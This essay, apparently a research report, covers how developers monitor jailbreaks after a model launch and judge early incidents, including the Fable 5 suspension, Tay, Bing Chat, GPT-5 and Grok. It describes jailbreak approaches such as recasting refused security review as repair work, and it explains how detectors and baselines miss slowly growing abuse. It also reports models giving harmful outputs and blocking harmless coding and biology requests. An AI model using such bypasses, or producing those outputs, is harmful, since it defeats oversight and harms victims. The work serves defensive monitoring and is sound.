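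With this drift, a developer's baseline count of flags could stay almost stable while many more jailbreaks got past the detector. Out of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the detector would catch 9,980 at first and 9,450 later, a fall of about 5%, but the number of missed attempts would rise from 20 to 550.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week. They added each week's new prompts to the training data and treated the detector's own labels for them as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Using the correct label for every prompt instead gave no further improvement.

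This worked only when the detector had enough correct labels to start with. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of labels instead of a month, retraining on the detector's own labels couldn't get the false positive rate down to 0.1%. At a 0.3% false positive rate, the retrained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when it had correct labels every week. At 1%, it did slightly worse than a detector they never updated. The result is a good reason not to rely on launch-week labels alone, although the first week in this dataset wasn't a model's launch week.

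A detector that learns from its own labels can also reinforce its mistakes. If it labels a new kind of attack as harmless, the next version learns to do the same. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of automated attack that weren't in their data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

A separate method, called active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It starts with prompts that have already produced a harmful answer and tests whether the same wording also gets answers to other harmful requests. But it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, so it is more useful for showing analysts new attack methods than for estimating the share of adversarial use when that share is small.

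The dataset can't show whether jailbreaking became more or less common, because most of its jailbreaks (3,000) came from a simulation that drew exactly ten prompts a day from a pool of 76 on the JailbreakChat website. Prompts with more votes, or whose votes were rising faster, were more likely to be drawn, so the sample roughly reflects which methods were popular. The pool was small, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector, so a detector facing real attackers could fall behind much faster.

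### What people still need to read

Every week, a developer should have people read a random sample of all sessions, including those the classifier didn't flag. It should keep the sampling method and the reviewers' instructions the same. Reviewers' standards can still drift, so each week's sample should include a few sessions from launch week that other reviewers have already judged.

Corrected flag rates can't replace this sample. When a classifier flags nothing, the correction formula can only return zero or a negative number, however many problems there are. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects.

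The AI judge in that system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. None of these notes made a conversation fail, because the check that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use them. A baseline of zero failures may therefore mean that nobody connected the alarm to the judge's notes.

The disadvantage of a random sample is the time it takes to read. If 0.2% of sessions are adversarial, a sample of 20,000 contains about 40 of them. The estimated share would have a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, small enough to detect a doubling within a week but not a rise of a fifth. Reading the sample at one minute per session would take more than 330 hours.

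The developer can get more from the same work by combining it with the classifier's flags:

estimated share = flag rate in all sessions + (share judged adversarial in the sample − flag rate in the sample)

If the classifier flags 0.7% of sessions both overall and in the sample, but reviewers judge only 0.2% of the sample to be adversarial, the estimate is 0.2%. The developer doesn't need to know the classifier's error rates, so the estimate remains valid when those rates change.

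How much this helps depends on the classifier's accuracy. In the earlier example, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the margin of error by about a fifth. At 0.5%, its false flags would add so much noise that the developer would do better to use the human judgments alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also combined a limited number of human labels with labels from AI models, in a test where the questions given to a model gradually became too hard for it. Adding the AI labels substantially shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate AI labels allowed tighter estimates.

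### When to change the baseline

A developer should decide before release when it will update the baseline. For example, it might reasonably start with figures from earlier launches, replace them with the new model's own data after four weeks, and update again at weeks 8 and 13 and then every three months. If the launch surge lasts longer, the first update should come later.

Without a schedule for updating the baseline, it's easy to raise it whenever an alarm becomes annoying. Frequent automatic updates can have the same effect. Suppose the developer resets the baseline each week to the previous week's level and investigates only rises of more than 10%. Persistent traffic that grows by exactly 10% a week would become almost 12 times as large in 26 weeks without prompting an investigation.

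*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found the same tradeoff in simulated groups of AI agents. Fixed baselines gave false alarms as the agents learned, while moving baselines missed an agent that turned harmful slowly. A developer can partly avoid this by keeping its old baselines and comparing each week with both the latest baseline and the level in week 8. Slow growth will eventually show up in the comparison with week 8.

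A new classifier needs its own baseline. The developer should run the old and new versions on the same sessions for at least a week to measure how much the new one changes the flag rate. It should also avoid updating the baseline during an unexplained alarm, since the new baseline might include the campaign that caused the alarm.

When an alarm goes off, the developer should first check whether the classifier or the mix of users has changed, then have people read some of the sessions that triggered it. Xie suggests recalibrating the system, switching to a fallback or suspending a feature, depending on what the developer finds. If the cause is a real campaign, the developer should leave those weeks out of the next baseline, or a second campaign of the same size will look normal.

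## Judging an incident in the first days

The first serious incident may come before a developer has a baseline to compare it with. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, US officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the model offline because of a reported jailbreak. People facing such a decision have to judge a single finding by what they can check in hours or days.

### Five questions

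It makes sense to start with the questions that are quickest to check and could make the rest unnecessary.

1. Did a safeguard fail? Investigators should reproduce the result on the released system and find out which safeguard let it through.
2. What did the output add to the tools people already had? They can give the same task to older models, rival models and a search engine.
3. How widely does the method work? They can try it on other harmful requests, including much harder ones.
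4. How many people can use it? This depends on how much skill it takes and whether anyone has published it.
5. Will it outlast the first repair? They can reword the attack and try it again once a fix is ready.

The second question matters most because the answers roughly multiply:

added harm = attempts per day × success rate × harm added per success × days until repair

Suppose 10,000 people a day try a jailbreak from a popular post, half of them succeed, and the developer blocks it after two days. That is 10,000 successes, but if the answers are in any public library, the added harm is close to zero. Another group keeps its method secret and makes five attempts a day, of which one succeeds, for 60 days. Those 60 successes could be far worse if each one gives an attacker something no other tool could. The first jailbreak would still get nearly all the headlines. (These numbers are invented.)

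In the first days, it can be hard to tell whether a model has been jailbroken. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said they had jailbroken it and posted screenshots of answers on topics such as explosives and cybersecurity. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that the separate safety classifiers still worked when the model was coaxed past its own refusals. But the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Both descriptions could be fair if one safeguard failed and another worked, so an early report should name the safeguard as well as the model.

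### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks after Fable 5 returned in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level comes from adding its scores on four axes.

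| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
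| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

Adding the scores can be equivalent to multiplying the answers, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If each point on an axis stands for a fixed multiple of risk, adding points multiplies the risks. This works only if a point means about the same multiple on every axis, and Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit".

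If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a weak, narrow jailbreak that anyone can find and use might score 1, 1, 4 and 4, for a total of 10. A powerful, broad one that only a few experts know might get the same total by scoring 4, 4, 1 and 1. Equal totals would be reasonable if the first had vastly more users, but few people would want an emergency team to treat the two the same way. Anthropic's draft partly deals with this by letting reviewers raise, but not lower, the calculated level, for example if a single output is severe enough to justify a response or a fix is unlikely soon.

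If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however many people can use the jailbreak. This is why, in the Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been serious in December 2021 is rated CJS-0 today.

A jailbreak's severity score is correct only for the day someone assigns it. Severity can fall as other tools gain the same capabilities, or rise if someone publishes a secret technique or finds a second use for it. A developer that rates a jailbreak in launch week should rate it again after the first repair and after any publication.

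The stopping rule's weakness is that its result depends on which tools the reviewer compares. Anthropic drafted the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, just after a dispute in which it had defended itself by arguing that other models could do the same thing. Under this rule, a developer that makes that argument successfully gets the lowest possible score. The rule could also make the whole industry less careful, because each company's weak safeguards would lower the severity score of the next company's jailbreak.

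CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank published before Anthropic's draft scale appeared, also rates already-available capabilities as low severity, so measuring what a jailbreak adds isn't just a convenient idea for Anthropic. Its four axes are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the output is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth, which has no direct equivalent among Anthropic's axes, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, through a longer conversation, or while an AI agent carries out a long task. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden paragraph may be much less useful than one that keeps an agent working on an attack for six hours.

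CNAS wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, and the National Security Agency to assess jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants and test it on models from across the industry. Moving the scoring from the developer to the agencies would be a clear improvement, but they would need enough staff to do it within days. Anthropic's scale also covers only cybersecurity, so it leaves out fraud and scams that involve no malware.

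### The report that took Fable 5 offline

Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in its first days and found that it would do some security work it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who describes the test in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

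Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, then described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

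People on each side gave Axios different accounts of Friday. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a 1 p.m. call that gave the 90-minute deadline but no details of the threat. A letter imposing export controls arrived a little after 5 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

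#### What each side argued

The government argued that only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a jailbreak that let people use a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). An official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same kind of threat because they fell short of Mythos's level.

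Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company's advice about security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had also stressed his concern about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown. That makes a plot to hurt Anthropic less likely, but it isn't evidence about the size of the threat.

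Anthropic replied on the day of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the jailbreak narrow and said it had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer could prevent every jailbreak. CNAS agreed that all models are vulnerable in principle.

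Most of the outside security experts quoted in the press sided with Anthropic. Moussouris wrote that the behavior was ordinary defensive work and "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defense. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). But most of them hadn't read Amazon's report, and Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for targets.

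Senator Mark Warner accepted that export limits on leading models might sometimes be justified, but told CyberScoop that the administration lacked a transparent process and was openly hostile to Anthropic (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months over military use of the company's models. Sacks denied that the dispute had anything to do with the order. Whoever is right, the suspension shows how worried or angry officials were, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

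#### Applying the questions

A safeguard failed at least in part, since Fable 5 did work it had refused when the researchers asked more directly. Moussouris disputes that this was a bypass, and most of the output supports her, because Anthropic's published list of cyber uses classifies fixing known vulnerabilities as benign. But in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The same list puts exploit development among the high-risk activities that Anthropic expects to block, so "routine defense" doesn't quite describe all of the output.

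The output seems to have added little beyond what other models could produce. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the finding scores zero on capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

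This comparison covers only the known and planted flaws in Amazon's test, so it can't show whether the same technique would get Fable 5 to find a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed testing this on real, unpatched code in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't. One group would look for the flaw using Fable 5 and the reported technique, without being told where it is, while others tried with the weaker models. If only the Fable 5 group succeeded, the government was right to worry.

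This was the main disagreement in June. Officials were thinking about what the jailbreak might unlock, while Anthropic was describing what it had unlocked so far. The experiment is directly relevant to both, and a developer with suitable code ready could probably run a small version in a few days.

Many people could have used the technique because it took no special skill with language models. Turning the results into working scripts did take manual effort. News reports soon made the general idea public. Together, the ease of use and the publicity would have made the incident urgent if the capability gain had been real.

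Officials may also have had information that they didn't share. According to Fortune (2026), Semafor reported that they suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware describes Semafor's reporting as a suspicion that such a group had accessed Mythos. Use of the jailbreak could make fixing Fable 5's safeguards an emergency, but access to Mythos would be a problem with Mythos accounts that no change to Fable 5's classifiers could solve. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks about the jailbreak.

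On the public evidence, the better first response would have been to block the technique, search the logs for earlier uses and run the comparison on harder code. A worldwide suspension would have made sense if that comparison had shown a large gain, or if officials had produced evidence that attackers were already using Fable 5 this way. The government's best argument is that Anthropic had called Mythos-class hacking abilities too dangerous for general release, so a pause of a few days might have done little harm as a precaution. But the public lost the model for 19 days, including people who would have used it to secure their own software.

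### What happened after Fable 5 returned

The government let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with the stricter classifier. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both "extraordinarily strong".

According to Tom's Hardware, Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities, but the classifier detects the request and sends it to an older model. Moussouris's claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior is therefore compatible with a block rate of over 99%. The block also applies to one described technique, and a determined user can try again. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make retrying much less useful.

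A more immediate problem was that it blocked harmless requests. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days about restrictions on coding and basic biology questions. The publisher discloses that one of its members sits on Amazon's board. Moussouris argued in a later post that "trigger-happy guardrails" were stopping defenders from finding bugs that would be there anyway.

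Somebody also claimed a new jailbreak almost immediately after the model returned. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) describes a thread by the researcher Vitto Rivabella as an online rumor, so the thread is weak evidence that the repair failed. The claim does show how quickly launch-week probing can start again. A model that returns after a famous ban may attract more probers than it did the first time.

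By July 10, a British agency had judged that OpenAI's latest model probably had cyber vulnerabilities similar to the one that led to the controls on Fable 5, according to a headline on Fortune's *Hacking* page. This supports Anthropic's claim that the weakness was common across the industry, though a shared weakness could still be dangerous.

Anthropic opened a bounty program for cyber jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned. The clearest later result is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, which reports that the company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for that model. The card's summary gives no number for less severe jailbreaks, so a reader can't tell whether the bounty hunters found none or twenty rated "high".

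The same document reports that Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, though it has stronger cyber capabilities than Fable 5. Less than three months after Fable 5 went offline over a technique for finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic had decided to let the public have much of that ability without a jailbreak. The new model still blocks riskier work, with a wider safety margin because it is more capable, but it wrongly flags fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch.

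The June reaction therefore probably overstated the later risk from Amazon's technique. I would be more certain if someone independent of Anthropic had published the comparison on harder code.

A comparison like that could still show that the technique works on more than Amazon tested. The evidence is also less complete for Fable 5 as a whole than for this one jailbreak. FAR.AI's failure to find a cheap universal jailbreak is reassuring, but its tests would not detect attackers who wait or go unnoticed.

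### Other launches, judged by what followed

Earlier incidents have a longer record to examine, but they are a biased sample because people remember launches that went badly. A company's response also changes what happens next, so if a model causes no trouble after a repair, the original warning may have been exaggerated or the repair may have worked.

#### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, on March 23, 2016. Users got it to post racist and otherwise offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack by some users and said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

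The messages did not give anyone a new capability, since anyone could already post insults on Twitter. The harm came from a well-known company's product publishing them to a large audience. So on the second question, the same harmful answer can deserve a different score in public than in a private chat.

Tay's first day was good evidence that it was unfit for public release as designed. Nobody can say how much abuse it would have received in month six, because it never had a period of steady use. Microsoft's experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot in China that Lee said had about 40 million users, had not prepared the company for Tay's American audience.

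#### Bing Chat

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group on February 7, 2023. Within about a week, users and journalists had published long conversations in which it became hostile or declared its love for them. Some of these people were testing the chatbot's limits, but Microsoft also concluded that long sessions could confuse the model. On February 17, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 a day.

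The failures were easy to miss in ordinary use because, by Microsoft's count, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The average failure rate across all chats would have been much lower than the rate in long ones. People who probed the model in the first week were useful because they kept talking after most people would have stopped.

Microsoft raised the limit in steps, reaching 30 turns per session by June, which suggests the company could manage the problem once it had identified it. The first week correctly showed the kind of failure. This is the clearest verdict here, because Microsoft confirmed the cause and changed the product to deal with it. It is much harder to say whether the week correctly showed the size of the problem, because Microsoft didn't publish weekly failure rates and the turn limit changed the conversations people could have.

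#### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. At least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Two of them got instructions for a Molotov cocktail. The speed was embarrassing because OpenAI had tested the model adversarially for about 5,000 hours. But getting instructions for a crude firebomb is a poor test of what a new model adds.

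The third group, the security company SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios. It gave the same model, GPT-5, a security score of 2.4% without any safety instructions and 43.4% with a basic set. Anyone reading a first-day score needs to know whether it describes the bare model or a product that people use.

Nearly a year later, The Wall Street Journal published a more worrying account, summarized in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. It reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk that summer, and staff kept finding problematic answers after release, but the company lowered the rating in the fall. It suspended the accounts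 involved but didn't report them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

The public claims from launch day understated this problem because they concerned a less serious kind of harm. They may not have understated how many people were asking, since the reported total has no weekly breakdown. Requests could have peaked in August 2025 or risen throughout the year. If 500 people made such requests, spread evenly over 50 weeks, OpenAI would have seen about ten of them in launch week and could easily have overlooked them among an enormous number of ordinary users.

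How much these answers added to what people could already find is also uncertain. A guide that a student can follow may contain only textbook information, and many of the people asking may have been testing the model's limits. The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots create new risks or just make existing information easier to find. The evidence that the later problem was worse than launch day suggested is therefore moderate for the kind of request people made, but weak for actual harm.

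#### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Many of the targets were women who had posted ordinary pictures of themselves, and some were children. Grok often complied, usually without a jailbreak, and posted the results publicly.

Three outside estimates give a sense of the scale. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted sexualized images over 24 hours, and Bloomberg reported her figures. The New York Times analyzed nine days of Grok's posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images.

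| Estimate | Period | Sexualized images | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | January 5–6 | 6,700 an hour | About 160,000 |
| The New York Times | December 31 to January 8 | 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 3 million | About 270,000 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. The Times counted sexualized images of women, for example, while the Center also included men and children. Nobody can tell from a finished picture whether the person in it had consented. But even the lowest estimate is far too high to be explained by a few hobbyists testing a new feature.

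On December 31, X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a picture of himself in a bikini. The Times counted about 300,000 Grok images of all kinds in the nine days before that and 4.4 million in the nine days after, roughly a fifteenfold increase. An estimate of the later volume based on the earlier days would have been far too low, although the kind of misuse was already visible.

X limited image generation in public posts to paying subscribers on January 9, and about a week later announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing. All three estimates end before these restrictions, so they can't show how far the daily count fell. Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced the second change. It produced sexualized images for 45 of their 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. These results show that the restrictions had large gaps, but the number of public images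 can drop sharply even if the success rate in a reporter's test stays high.

The earliest days correctly showed what people would use the feature for but understated how often they would do it. The evidence for both is strong up to January 8. The misuse likely continued after that, since Reuters' requests succeeded, but its extent is unknown.

Grok is also the hardest of these cases to rate on a jailbreak scale. No safeguard had to fail, and software for making fake nude images already existed, so a reviewer might have answered the first two questions with "no" and "not much". But Grok added speed, a low price and an audience, on a site where the victims and their acquaintances could see the images. For a feature like this, the comparison with existing tools has to include how many more people will use it and how far the output will spread.
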